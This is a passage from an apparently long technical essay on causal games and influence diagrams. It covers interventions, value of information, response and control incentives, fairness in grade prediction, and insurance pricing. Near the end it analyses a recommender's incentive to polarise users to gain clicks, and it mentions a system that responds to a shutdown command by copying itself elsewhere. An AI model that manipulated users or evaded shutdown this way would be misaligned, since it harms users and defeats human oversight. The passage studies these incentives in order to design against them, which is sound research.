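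| kept from everyone-goes equilibrium | 7/2 | 7/2 | $\tfrac74+\tfrac52 r$ |
| reset after an announcement | – | 7/2 | 17/4 |

The same lottery gives the worker 15/4 if the firm keeps its policy from the half-and-half equilibrium, and 17/4 if the firm learns of the lottery. The gain comes entirely from non-graduates, whom the system previously rejected one time in five.

No equilibrium of the original game has workers enrolling at random, because both types would have to be indifferent, and that would require $x-y$ to equal both ⅕ and ⅖. So we can say what happens if someone imposes the lottery's rule, but the question of what to expect if workers were *seen* to follow it in the unaltered game has no answer. The distinction between observing and intervening applies to policies as well as to ordinary variables.

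### When only some of the agents know

Hammond and colleagues' two kinds of intervention cover the cases where all the agents know of a change or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows any subset of agents to know of any subset of changes. In one of its examples, the worker has another job offer that the firm does not know about, and the firm has new hiring quotas that it has not disclosed to the worker.

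They build every intervention from four primitive types:

- changing the table that governs an ordinary variable, which may also change its parents (setting the variable to a fixed value is the simplest case);
- changing a mechanism variable, such as a payoff table or the way an agent chooses its decision rule;
- adding an ordinary variable;
- removing one.

Their first theorem states that these four suffice for any intervention. The proof adds every variable of the new game, removes every variable of the old one, and then attaches the new rationality relations. This gives little guidance on finding a short description of a change.

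Their second theorem shows that an analyst can always order the changes, undoing some along the way if necessary, so that the game as each agent knows it appears at some stage. At each stage, the analyst solves the game and fixes the policies of the agents who know of no further changes. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable in general and try it only on small teaching examples. Their algorithm also draws one rational outcome at random at each stage. If the firm does not know that everyone has been sent to university, a single run would return one value from the range −3/2 to 7/2, with no indication that other values are possible.

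Mishra and colleagues illustrate taxes, which are changes to payoffs, with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each choose to cooperate or defect. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A designer who wanted to maximise jail time could raise the sentence for mutual defection to just under five years each. Defecting would still be each prisoner's best reply to either choice by the other, so both would defect whether or not they knew of the new sentence.

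When an agent can commit to a policy, whether the other agents know about it matters a great deal. Mishra and colleagues use a two-player game from Letchford and Conitzer, in which a leader chooses the top or bottom row and a follower chooses the left or right column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the only equilibrium is top and left, which gives the leader 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower learns of it, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. In a mechanised graph, the commitment is an intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule but keeps the arrow from that rule to the follower's rule. Committing to a coin flip between the rows gives the leader 3½. The best commitment is to play top with probability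 ⅔, which gives the leader 3⅔ if the follower, who is then indifferent, chooses right.

If the leader commits to bottom without telling the follower, the follower keeps playing left. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in this case as 2, but it is 1 under the payoffs they list. So a secret commitment is worse for the leader than none, and all the benefit of committing comes from the follower's response to it.

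### Solving the altered game without a graph

A game theorist could object that none of this requires a new kind of diagram, because an analyst can fix one player's strategy and solve again in any standard form of game. A four-cell table was enough for the commitment example, and the sixteen-cell table of expected payoffs for the job-market game is enough to find the effect of the lottery. If the firm knows about the lottery, the analyst replaces the worker's policy with an even mixture of "always go" and "never go", then finds the firm's best reply. If the lottery is secret, the analyst solves the table first and then replaces the worker's policy.

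The objection is right about the numbers, but even before anyone has specified probabilities or payoffs, the graph shows whose response needs recomputing. If the lottery is announced, it shows that only the hiring rule does, because the intervention has cut every arrow into the university rule. In the variant where the firm cares only about degrees, a change in the cost of studying cannot affect the firm's best response to a graduate or a non-graduate. An analyst could not see this from the sixteen numbers alone, and would have to recalculate them after every change to costs or temperament odds.

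This is also useful in design. Suppose a regulator wants the firm's best hiring policy not to depend on which workers choose to study. Mishra and colleagues point out that hiding the degree from the hiring system achieves this. Once the system no longer observes *university*, the collider there closes, leaving no open path from the university rule to the firm's utility. The result holds for any payoffs.

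The graph also represents both secret and announced changes as interventions on variables, so one model can hold both. A secret change acts on an ordinary variable, and an announced change acts on a mechanism variable. With a payoff table, the analyst has to keep track of who knows what separately. Game trees can also be extended to handle both kinds of change, so the graph improves on how game trees are usually used more than on what they could express.

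The saving is small in the job-market game because the two decision rules depend on each other, so an announced change to the temperament odds or to anyone's payoffs can require solving the whole game again. The saving is larger when the graph of mechanisms has few loops and the analyst can solve the game piece by piece.

The graph and the table don't determine which equilibrium the agents will play, and whether a change helps or hurts can depend on which one they play. The announced lottery gives the worker 17/4, which is more than in the half-and-half and everyone-goes equilibria but less than in the no-university equilibrium. Stricter equilibrium concepts don't always settle the matter. Trembling-hand perfection, one of those that Hammond and colleagues carry over to MAIDs, requires policies to be the limit of equilibria in which agents occasionally make mistakes. Every value of $q$ satisfies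 it, because if lazy workers enrol by mistake twice as often as hard-working ones, a graduate is hard-working with probability exactly ⅓, and any $q$ is a best response.

One approach is to claim only what holds in every equilibrium. Mishra and colleagues imagine moving the job-market game to "EffortVille", where everyone is hard-working and both sides know it. Every equilibrium there guarantees an applicant the job, so the move can't make an applicant's chances worse. In the original game, the half-and-half equilibrium gives an applicant a chance of only 17/20. (Mishra and colleagues say 9/10, which is the figure for hard-working applicants alone.) Such a guarantee is possible only when the equilibria of the altered game agree closely enough.

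A further difficulty is that the game may not be common knowledge. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs, and do not relax this assumption. Mishra and colleagues let different agents know of different interventions, but an agent's best response may also depend on what it thinks the others know. They show this, perhaps unintentionally, in another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The designer changes the payoffs so that both prisoners go free if both cooperate, and tells Alice but not Bob. Mishra and colleagues reason that Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Bob sees only mutual defection. If Alice picks at random between cooperating and defecting, and Bob defects, the reward for cooperation raises the expected total sentence from 4 years to 4½.

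But this assumes that Alice thinks Bob knows about the intervention. If she knows he doesn't, she expects him to defect, so her best reply is also to defect, which leaves the total at 4. The paper's own procedure, which fixes Bob's policy before Alice chooses, seems to lead to the same result. Even if she thinks Bob knows, defecting is never worse for her than cooperating, and is better if he defects. The record of who knows about which intervention is the same whether or not Alice realises that Bob doesn't know, so the record alone isn't enough to predict what she will do.

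## What each agent knows when it decides

A regulator who hides applicants' degrees from a hiring system changes what the system knows, but not the payoffs or the facts about the applicants. The third premise in the argument for causal games is that designers control what an AI system observes, so a model should let an analyst add or remove each observation. In a causal game, the analyst does this by drawing or erasing one information edge.

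The premise suits a system that receives a fixed set of inputs better than it suits an agent that can look things up for itself. For such an agent, searching is a decision, so the diagram needs one node for the search and another for the results.

### Information edges and information sets

Game trees represent knowledge through information sets, which are groups of decision nodes that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent's strategy must be the same at every node in a set. In an example from Blum and colleagues, Alice chooses between two actions, Bob makes a choice without seeing hers, and Alice then moves again, knowing both earlier moves. Bob's two nodes form one information set, while each of the four nodes at Alice's second move forms its own. As a MAID, the same game has three decision nodes, with arrows into Alice's second decision from her first and from Bob's. To let Bob see Alice's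 first move, an analyst splits his information set in the tree or adds an arrow from her first decision to his in the MAID.

The two notations can express the same knowledge. When Hammond and colleagues convert a MAID into a tree, they put two nodes of a decision in the same information set exactly when the decision's parents have the same values at both. They prove that the conversion preserves Nash equilibria.

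However, the diagram is easier to read and edit. In the job-market tree, the hiring system's four nodes fall into two information sets, one for graduates and one for everyone else. A reader has to compare the paths to those nodes to find that the system can't see temperament. In the diagram, the missing arrow from *temperament* to *hiring* shows this. Each extra yes-or-no observation doubles the number of information sets in the tree but adds only one arrow to the diagram, although the decision rule also doubles in length.

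Information edges also represent memory. An agent has perfect recall if each of its decisions has incoming edges from all its earlier decisions and from everything it observed when making them. Designers may not want this, and might clear a system's memory between tasks, which removes some of these edges. Hammond and colleagues show that if an agent forgets too much, the game may have no Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision.

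The basic payoff-local models have no arrows of this kind, so an analyst cannot hide something from an agent by erasing an edge. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2012) defines an action-graph game by its agents, their actions, a graph of those actions and the payoffs. In both action-graph games and graphical games, each agent moves once, without seeing what the others do.

### When an observation is worth having

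Let $\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M)$ be the highest expected utility that an agent can attain in a model $\mathcal M$. An observation $X$ is *material* to the agent's decision $D$ if erasing the arrow from $X$ to $D$ lowers this maximum:

$$\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{X\not\to D})<\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M).$$

Value of information extends materiality to variables that the agent does not observe. A variable $X$ has value of information if adding the arrow $X\to D$ would make it material. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision $D$, because an arrow from one of them to $D$ would create a loop.

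Everitt and colleagues give a graphical test for whether a diagram with a single decision admits value of information for $X$.

1. Add the arrow $X\to D$ if it is missing.
2. Treat as known the decision and everything the agent observes apart from $X$.
3. Look for an open path from $X$ to any of the agent's utility nodes downstream of $D$, written $\mathbf U^D$.

The diagram admits value of information exactly when d-separation fails:

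$$X \not\perp \mathbf U^D \mid \big(\mathrm{Pa}_D\cup\{D\}\big)\setminus\{X\}.$$

The known set includes the decision because otherwise the new arrow would open the path $X\to D\to U$, and every variable would pass the test. It includes the other observations because a variable related to utility only through them gives the agent no further information about it.

As with other tests based on d-separation, a negative result means that knowing $X$ has no value whatever the numbers in the model, while a positive one means only that some choice of numbers gives it value. Everitt and colleagues had to prove the second claim separately, because an open path guarantees only that utility *may* depend on $X$, and utility can depend on $X$ even when knowing $X$ wouldn't improve the decision. Suppose every post gets the same number of extra clicks at weekends. Clicks then depend on the day, but knowing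 the day would not help a recommender choose a post.

To apply the test to one agent in a game, an analyst can fix the other agents' policies, which turns their decisions into chance variables. In the job-market game, *university* passes the test as an observation for the hiring system, because the path *university* ← *temperament* → *firm's utility* is open. The diagram therefore allows the degree to have value of information, but the degree has none if the worker keeps to the policy from any of the three kinds of equilibrium. The firm's expected utility is ½ in all of them, and it would also be ½ if the firm hired everybody without looking at degrees. Even in the half-and-half equilibrium, where only hard-working applicants have degrees, the firm does no better by rejecting non-graduates than by hiring them. Seeing degrees would raise the firm's expected utility by 1 if all the hard-working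 workers studied and none of the lazy ones did, but no equilibrium has that pattern.

Players can also reason this way about one another. *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* (Thwaites and Smith, 2017) divides what a player has observed into required and superfluous information. The superfluous information is independent of the player's utility, given the decision and the required information. If the structure of the diagram is common knowledge and everyone maximises expected utility, each player can delete everyone's superfluous information and study a simpler game. Players don't need to know one another's exact payoffs to do this.

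Thwaites and Smith report that the method has had limited use because many games are too asymmetric for an influence diagram. In one of their examples, a prospector can test some ground for oil or pass the test to a rival. If the rival tests, the prospector regains the option to drill only if the result is bad. The prospector's drilling decision therefore exists on only some branches of the game tree, but a diagram with a single *drill* node has to include it on all of them, with a dummy action where there is nothing to decide. Who did the test matters to the drilling decision after a good result but not after a bad one, and neither drawing an arrow nor leaving it out can express this. Thwaites and Smith instead use a chain event graph, which they build from the tree by merging nodes that have identical futures.

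### Showing the hiring system an applicant's temperament

Suppose the firm introduces a personality test that reveals temperament without error. This adds an arrow from *temperament* to *hiring*. *Temperament* already has an arrow into the firm's utility, which nothing can block, so the diagram admits value of information. If the firm instead cares only whether the applicant has a degree, no open path connects *temperament* to its utility once *university* and *hiring* are known, so the test would have no value to the firm.

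With the original payoffs, the system now hires only hard-working applicants. This raises the firm's expected utility from ½ to 1½, so the firm should be willing to pay up to 1 per applicant for the test. The worker no longer gains anything by studying, so a hard-working worker doesn't go to university and gets 5, while a lazy one gets 0. The worker's expected utility is 2½, compared with 5, 4 or 3½ before, depending on the equilibrium.

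These figures apply when workers know about the personality test. If they don't, they keep their old policies, and some of them pay for degrees that no longer help.

| Original equilibrium | Worker, no test | Worker, secret test | Worker, announced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-university | 5 | 2½ | 2½ |
| half-and-half | 4 | 2¼ | 2½ |
| everyone-goes | 3½ | 1 | 2½ |

With the test, the firm gets 1½ in every row, whether or not the workers know about the test. The worker's 2½ under an announced test comes from a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which no agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. In another Nash equilibrium, the system would reject hard-working applicants who lack a degree. All hard-working workers then study, so the system never has to carry out this threat, and the worker expects only 2.

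The new arrow also simplifies the analysis. The path that made the university rule relevant to the hiring rule runs through *temperament*, and it is blocked once the system observes temperament. The hiring rule then no longer depends on the university rule, so an analyst can solve the hiring decision first and the worker's decision afterwards. The firm could also stop asking about the degree without losing anything.

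In this example, extra information helps the agent that receives it. Extra information never hurts a single agent in a fixed environment, but it can hurt an agent when other agents react to what that agent knows.

### Taking an observation away

Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and therefore their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. By the test, the predictor could lose access to gender without becoming less accurate, but losing access to the high school may make it less accurate. Removing one observation can, however, make another more valuable.

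While the predictor sees the high school, race has no value of information, because the school blocks the path from race to grades. If the designers remove the school from the inputs, that path opens, and race can have value of information in the diagram. A designer should then check the remaining inputs for anything that correlates with race. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor can gain access to a sensitive attribute through such unexpected correlations, and suggest that analysing value of information may help detect the problem early.

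Hammond and colleagues' main economic example removes an observation from two agents at once. It concerns UK home insurance, where firms attracted customers with a low price in the first year and charged them more on renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, proposed to ban firms from charging new and existing customers different prices. Hammond and colleagues model a market with two firms and one customer, and take most of the numbers from 2013 to 2018 data.

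The customer already has a policy with one of the firms, and values a policy at £296. Supplying one costs a firm £206. Of all customers, 72% are savvy and can switch firms, which costs them £38, while the other 28% are inert and never switch. Hammond and colleagues assume that 60% of all customers start with the first firm. Each firm knows whether the customer is its own, but not whether the customer is savvy.

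In the diagram, an information edge runs from *current insurer* to each firm's pricing decision, and the ban removes both edges. The firms would still know who their customers were, but they could not use that knowledge to set prices, so their prices would be the same as if they did not know. Since the firms learn of the ban before they set their prices, this is a pre-policy intervention. A second intervention combines the ban with cutting switching costs to zero, because the regulator had also proposed making it easier to switch.

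| | No intervention | Ban | Ban and no switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's price for its own customers | £244 | £288 | £224 |
| Second firm's price for its own customers | £244 | £250 | £224 |
| Price for new customers | £206 | same as for existing ones | £224 |
| Customer's expected utility | 52 | 23.2 | 72 |

Without the ban, a firm can charge its own customers £38 more than its rival's offer before savvy ones leave. Customers end up with 296 − 244 = 52 if they stay and 296 − 206 − 38 = 52 if they switch. Under the ban, the first firm's customers end up with 8, whether they stay and pay £288 or switch and pay £250 plus £38. The second firm's customers end up with 46. The average is 0.6 · 8 + 0.4 · 46 = 23.2. Hammond and colleagues give 23.12, which seems to be a slip.

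The regulator expected fewer customers to switch, switchers to pay more, renewing customers to pay less, and customers as a whole to gain. Hammond and colleagues find support for only the first two predictions. Renewing customers pay £250 or £288 instead of £244. They explain that a firm that must charge everyone the same price earns more by exploiting customers who will not leave than by cutting its price to attract others.

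But the reported prices under the ban do not form an equilibrium of the model as described. At £288 and £250, savvy customers of the first firm are indifferent between staying and switching. If they stay, the second firm earns 0.4 · 44 = 17.6 per customer in the market, but could earn about 35.8 by charging £249 and attracting them. If they switch, the first firm earns about 13.8, but could earn 48.6 by charging £287 and keeping them. The price of £224 is not an equilibrium either, because at least one firm would gain by charging £223, however the customers divide between the two.

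The conclusion that the ban alone doesn't help customers still holds after this correction. As long as neither firm sells below cost, each can charge £243 and keep all its customers, so in any equilibrium it earns at least £37 for each customer it started with. A policy creates at most 296 − 206 = £90 of value to share, which leaves customers with at most £53 on average, compared with £52 before the ban. No one has yet solved the game with randomised prices, so the size of their loss is uncertain.

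Hammond and colleagues call the model "highly simplified", and it covers a single period with identical firms and only two types of customer. They also admit that the causal structure adds little here, since the analysis only involves solving a slightly different game with two arrows missing. The example shows that a diagram can express a real policy proposal as the removal of an observation, but their claim that the diagram saves effort in larger games needs other evidence.

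### Private information in payoff-local games

Researchers have extended one-shot payoff graphs to include private information, so it is unfair to compare causal games only with the basic graphs. The standard way to model private information is a Bayesian game, in which each agent has a *type* that represents what it privately knows. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* defines such a game by the agents' actions and types, a probability distribution over all combinations of types, and payoffs that depend on both types and actions. In its deterrence example, the adversary is one of two types, with probabilities ¼ and ¾, and neither type attacks in equilibrium. A strategy gives an action for each type, so an agent can use all its private information.

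*Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (2012) describes a graphical version, in which each agent's payoff depends on only a few others. If no payoff involves more than $k$ agents, the size of the payoff tables grows exponentially with $k$ but only linearly with the number of agents. The distribution over types must also be compact, and authors typically assume that the agents' types are independent. That assumption rules out the personality test, because the hiring system can see the worker's temperament only if its type always matches the worker's.

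Action-graph games can include types too. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) explains that each type gets its own set of actions, so the number of nodes is the number of types multiplied by the number of actions, while the structure of the action graph stays the same. In a one-shot version of the job-market game, the hiring system has four plans, each specifying what to do with graduates and with everyone else. If it can also see temperament, it has two types with four plans each, so its part of the graph grows to eight nodes. A reader can see from the graph that the system is better informed, but has to look up the table of type probabilities to find out what it has learned.

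An analyst can add or remove observations in these models by changing the types and their probabilities. Given all the numbers, the analyst can solve the game with and without an observation and compare the agent's payoffs. For a market with hundreds of firms, each competing with a few neighbours, a payoff-local model may be the only one small enough to solve this way. But the graph shows who affects whose payoff, not which facts a type reveals. That link is in a table, so the analyst cannot trace a path from a fact to an agent's utility before the numbers are supplied. This limitation applies less to the temporal action-graph games of *Temporal Action-Graph Games* (2012), which represent sequences of moves under imperfect information and include a Bayesian network.

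## Reading response and control incentives off a diagram

If an open path connects a fact to an agent's utility, knowing the fact may help the agent. Similar tests show which variables an agent has reason to respond to or control. Everitt and colleagues prove them in *Agent Incentives* for one agent making one decision. They consider this enough to describe a system that learns to make predictions, or the choice of a whole policy in reinforcement learning.

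The tests assume a structural causal model that is complete except for the decision's function, which the agent's policy supplies. Let $\varepsilon$ stand for the values of all the exogenous variables, which we can think of as the circumstances. Once the agent has a policy, the circumstances determine the values of all the other variables. $D(\varepsilon)$ is the decision the agent makes in circumstances $\varepsilon$, and $D_x(\varepsilon)$ is the one it would have made in the same circumstances if someone had set $X$ to $x$.

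### Removing observations that cannot help

An agent often sees things that are no use to it. In one version of the calorie recommender, Everitt and colleagues add an estimate of walking distance that comes entirely from the step count. The system sees both, so the estimate gives it no further information. An observation is *requisite* if it passes the test for value of information and *nonrequisite* if it fails. The *minimal reduction* of a diagram is the diagram without the information edges from nonrequisite observations. In this example, it keeps the edge from the step count but not the one from the estimate.

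Erasing several edges at once needs some justification. An agent with two copies of the same thermometer reading can lose either copy without harm, but not both. This problem doesn't arise with d-separation, because if each of several observations is d-separated from utility given the decision and all the other observations, then the whole group is d-separated from utility given the decision and the remaining observations.

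At least one optimal policy therefore uses only requisite observations. It can be constructed from any optimal policy by having the agent always act as if it had seen one possible combination of values for the nonrequisite observations. The agent loses no expected utility, because those observations carry no further information about the utility it can affect.

### Response incentives

A policy responds to $X$ if setting $X$ to some value would change the decision in at least one set of circumstances. The change to $X$ is a post-policy intervention. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it:

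$$\text{for every optimal }\pi^*\text{ there are } x,\varepsilon \text{ such that } D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon).$$

A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$, meaning a chain of arrows that all point towards the decision. Changes in $X$ can then affect what the agent observes, even if it doesn't observe $X$ itself, and the reduction ensures that the last arrow in the path comes from an observation worth using.

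The test is *sound*, which means that when it finds no path, no choice of probabilities and payoffs can produce the incentive. This is because some optimal policy uses only requisite observations, and without a path in the reduction, changing $X$ can't affect that policy's decision. One optimal policy that doesn't respond to $X$ is enough to rule out the incentive.

The test is also *complete*, meaning that whenever it finds a path, some choice of probabilities and payoffs produces the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing one. In the simplest case, a hidden coin $S$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $X$ normally equals 1, and the agent observes $W=X\cdot S$. It chooses $D$ from $\{-1,0,1\}$ and receives $S\cdot D$. Copying $W$ always earns 1, and only a policy that always matches the coin does as well. Setting $X$ to 0 makes $W$ always 0, so $D$ can't depend on the coin and can't always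 match it. Every optimal policy must therefore respond to $X$.

When the open path passes through a collider, the construction uses a kind of encryption. The agent sees one coin, $S_0$, and the product $S_0S_1$, and its payoff is $S_1\cdot D$. Neither observation alone reveals $S_1$, but multiplying them does, so the agent needs both.

### Predicting grades

The university's grade predictor illustrates the test's purpose. It observes each applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. As before, race affects grades through high school, and gender doesn't affect them.

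Both race and gender have a directed path to the prediction, so a predictor could respond to either. The minimal reduction removes the edge from gender, because gender is a nonrequisite observation, and keeps the edge from the school. The path from race through the school remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

Response incentives matter for a standard called counterfactual fairness. A predictor violates this standard if changing an applicant's race or gender, along with whatever that change affects, would change the probabilities of its predictions for that applicant. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates the standard for an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute.

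Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools. For 60% of applicants, race determines the school, with each group going to a different one. The other 40% are equally likely to attend either. At one school 90% of pupils get high grades, and at the other 10% do. The table shows how well the best predictor does with different observations, and how many predictions would change if each applicant's race were different.

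| Predictor sees | Correct predictions | Predictions that would change with race |
|---|---|---|
| school and gender | 90% | 60% |
| gender | 50% | none |
| gender and race | 74% | all |
| school, gender and race | 90% | 60% |

Hiding the school from the predictor removes the response incentive, because no path then leads from race to the prediction. It also leaves the predictor with no useful information about grades. To make it accurate without restoring the incentive, designers would have to give it information that is relevant to grades and that race does not affect.

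The first and second rows also show that a variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, and vice versa. When the predictor can see the school, most of its predictions depend on race, although learning race would not improve them. Hiding the school removes this dependence, but learning race would then raise accuracy from 50% to 74%. A designer who checked only whether the predictor would benefit from knowing race would approve the first design, which counterfactual fairness rules out.

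Some people would object to calling every use of the school unfair. The test can't settle that, because it detects any path from race to the prediction. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to find a criterion that separates acceptable paths from unacceptable ones.

### Value of control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how that variable behaves. Formally, let $\mathcal M_{g^X}$ be the model in which some other function $g^X$, with the same parents and the same exogenous variable, governs $X$. With $\mathcal V^*$ again standing for the agent's highest attainable expected utility, the value of control is positive if

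$$\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{g^X})>\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M)\quad\text{for at least one } g^X.$$

A diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

In the Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. He may value controlling the weather, which affects the grass directly. He may also value controlling the forecast, because a more accurate one would help him decide when to water. In the full diagram, the newspaper also has a path to the grass through his decision. But it is nonrequisite, so the reduction removes that path, and controlling the newspaper has no value.

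The soundness argument again uses the policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. Replacing the function for $X$ doesn't change the diagram, so some optimal policy in the altered model still ignores them. If $X$ has no path to utility in the reduction, the change to $X$ doesn't affect utility under that policy, and the agent could have done equally well without the change. The completeness proof has two cases. If the path to utility avoids the decision, every variable on it copies $X$, which is normally 0, so setting $X$ to 1 raises utility by 1. If the path runs through the decision, the proof reuses the coin example, with $X$ normally 0. The observation is then blank unless the agent sets $X$ to 1, and the whole gain comes from better information.

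Value of control is of little use for predicting how an agent will behave, because it includes things the agent cannot bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that a chess program would always count as having an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. It proposes a narrower concept, which the 2021 paper renamed the instrumental control incentive.

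### Nested counterfactuals and instrumental control

There are two conditions for an agent to gain or lose by way of its effect on $X$. The decision must affect $X$, and $X$ must affect utility. If $\mathcal U$ is the sum of the agent's utility nodes, a *nested counterfactual*, $\mathcal U_{X_d}$, combines the two conditions in one quantity, which an analyst can compute in three steps:

1. Fix the circumstances and let the agent make its usual decision.
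2. Work out the value that $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$ instead. This is $X_d$.
3. Return to the usual decision, set $X$ to that value, and compute the utility.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. Doing so may change students' test results directly and may also change how many attend. If the lecture is not online, the nested counterfactual is the test result students would get without an online lecture but with the attendance an online lecture would have produced. It isolates the part of the decision's effect that comes through attendance.

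There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, in a situation where the agent observes $\mathrm{pa}_D$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]\neq \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U\mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

A diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from $D$ to a utility node through $X$ (or ends at $X$, if $X$ is itself a utility node). This criterion is sound because if no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, a different decision would leave $X$ unchanged, and if none leads from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ does not affect utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. To prove completeness, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that $U=D$. Then $D=1$ is the only optimal decision, and replacing $X$ with the value it would have had under $D=0$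 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

This test doesn't need the minimal reduction, because the reduction only erases arrows into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it.

### Recommending content

In the 2021 diagram of a recommender, the user's original opinions shape the system's model of those opinions, and the system sees that model when it chooses posts. The posts and the original opinions together determine the user's later opinions. Clicks, which are the utility, depend on both the posts and the later opinions. The tests give these results:

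| Variable | Admits value of control | Admits response incentive | Admits instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| original opinions | yes | yes | no |
| system's model of opinions | yes | yes | no |
| later opinions | yes | no | yes |
| clicks | yes | no | yes |

The designers want the system to adapt to users' interests, so they should welcome the response incentive on original opinions. They don't want it to change opinions in order to get clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict clicks from the user's preferences, and rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Later opinions then have no path to the utility, so the control incentive on them disappears. The system still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to offer posts the user would like.

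How much this changes the system's behaviour depends on the numbers. In this example, the user starts out moderate. $D=1$ means the system shows polarising posts, $D=0$ means it shows neutral ones, and $O=1$ means the user's later opinion is polarised. As before, the posts determine the later opinion, so $O=D$. The table compares three ways clicks could depend on posts and opinions.

| Clicks | Neutral posts | Polarising posts | Polarising posts, opinion held moderate | Best posts for predicted clicks |
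|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5+D+2O$ | 5 | 8 | 6 | polarising |
| $5-D+4O$ | 5 | 8 | 4 | neutral |
| $5+5D-2O$ | 5 | 8 | 10 | polarising |

The fourth column gives the nested counterfactual, which differs from 8 in every row, so all three recommenders have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The nested counterfactual is also the number of clicks an accurate model would predict for polarising posts shown to the original, moderate user. For neutral posts, the model would predict 5.

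In the second row, polarising posts put the user off, and the recommender benefits from them only because they change the user's mind. The new objective makes neutral posts the better choice. In the first row, the posts are attractive enough in themselves that the recommender keeps showing them, so the user still ends up polarised even though the new objective has removed the incentive to change their opinions. Everitt and colleagues are clear that their concept leaves out side effects of this kind. The first row could satisfy designers who object to a system that changes people's opinions as a means to its goal, but not those who object to polarised users.

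"Incentive" is a poor word for the third row, because the recommender loses two clicks when the user's opinion shifts and would prefer the user to stay moderate. The case still meets the definition, which requires a difference in utility but not a gain. A stricter concept, which Everitt and colleagues attribute to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, depends on whether the agent would act differently if its decision could not influence the variable. Only the second recommender would act differently. The graphical condition is the same for both concepts, so an analyst needs numbers to tell the three recommenders apart.

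The remedy also depends on how the designers train the click model. If it learns from users after earlier posts have changed their opinions, its predictions include the effects of manipulation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. If the designers instead keep updating the model from the same user's later clicks, they create a path from posts through later opinions and the click model to future rewards, and the incentive can return.

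### What a positive result is worth

A critic might say that these tests prove very little, because a diagram that "admits" an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible. The numbers in the completeness proofs are chosen to produce the incentive, and a real system may have different ones. If an arrow runs from opinions to clicks but the actual effect is zero, the diagram admits a control incentive that the recommender doesn't have. The tests also can't rank incentives by strength, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

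Still, a negative result holds for any choice of numbers, and safety arguments can often rely on negative results. The theorem in *MONA* is a good example. It claims that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has control incentives, but the path test behind that claim shows only that the diagram admits them. This matters little, because the case for the method depends on the other half of the theorem. Under MONA, no path runs from the current action through a later state to the rewards that count for that action, so the agent has no control incentive on later states, whatever the numbers are.

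But a negative result is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the missing arrows. An analyst who is unsure about every relationship and draws all the possible arrows will be able to rule out almost no incentives. To rule one out for the redesigned recommender, the analyst has to be confident that posts can't influence the click model, which depends on how the company runs its training.

The diagram test is much less useful when designers want an incentive, because it shows only that the diagram admits one. Everitt and colleagues note that a system should have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. If the diagram has no suitable path from the button to the decision, the test will reveal the designers' mistake. If it has one, some choice of payoffs would make every optimal policy respond, but the designers still have to check whether theirs does. Even a response incentive doesn't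 guarantee the right response, since a system that copies itself to another computer when told to shut down is also responding to the command. In the forum post, Everitt and colleagues leave for further work the question of when an agent will respond appropriately.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

All three definitions refer to optimal policies, and training rarely produces one. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour that assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A trained system may fail to find a form of manipulation that would serve its objective, or pick up habits that its objective doesn't reward.

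The grade predictor shows that the second problem arises even at the optimum. Suppose a third school sends exactly half its pupils on to high grades. Predicting high grades for its girls and low grades for its boys is then as accurate as any other rule, so an optimal predictor can treat gender unfairly. There is still no response incentive on gender, since other optimal policies ignore it. If 51% of the school's pupils got high grades, the same rule would be only one percentage point less accurate at that school than the best rule. A small quirk in the training data could easily outweigh that difference. The lack of a response incentive therefore means that the objective doesn't require the use of gender, but designers still have to check whether the trained predictor uses it.

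One reply is that incentives describe the direction in which training pushes, and that this becomes more informative as training improves. But the forum post notes that computational constraints, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment also shape behaviour.

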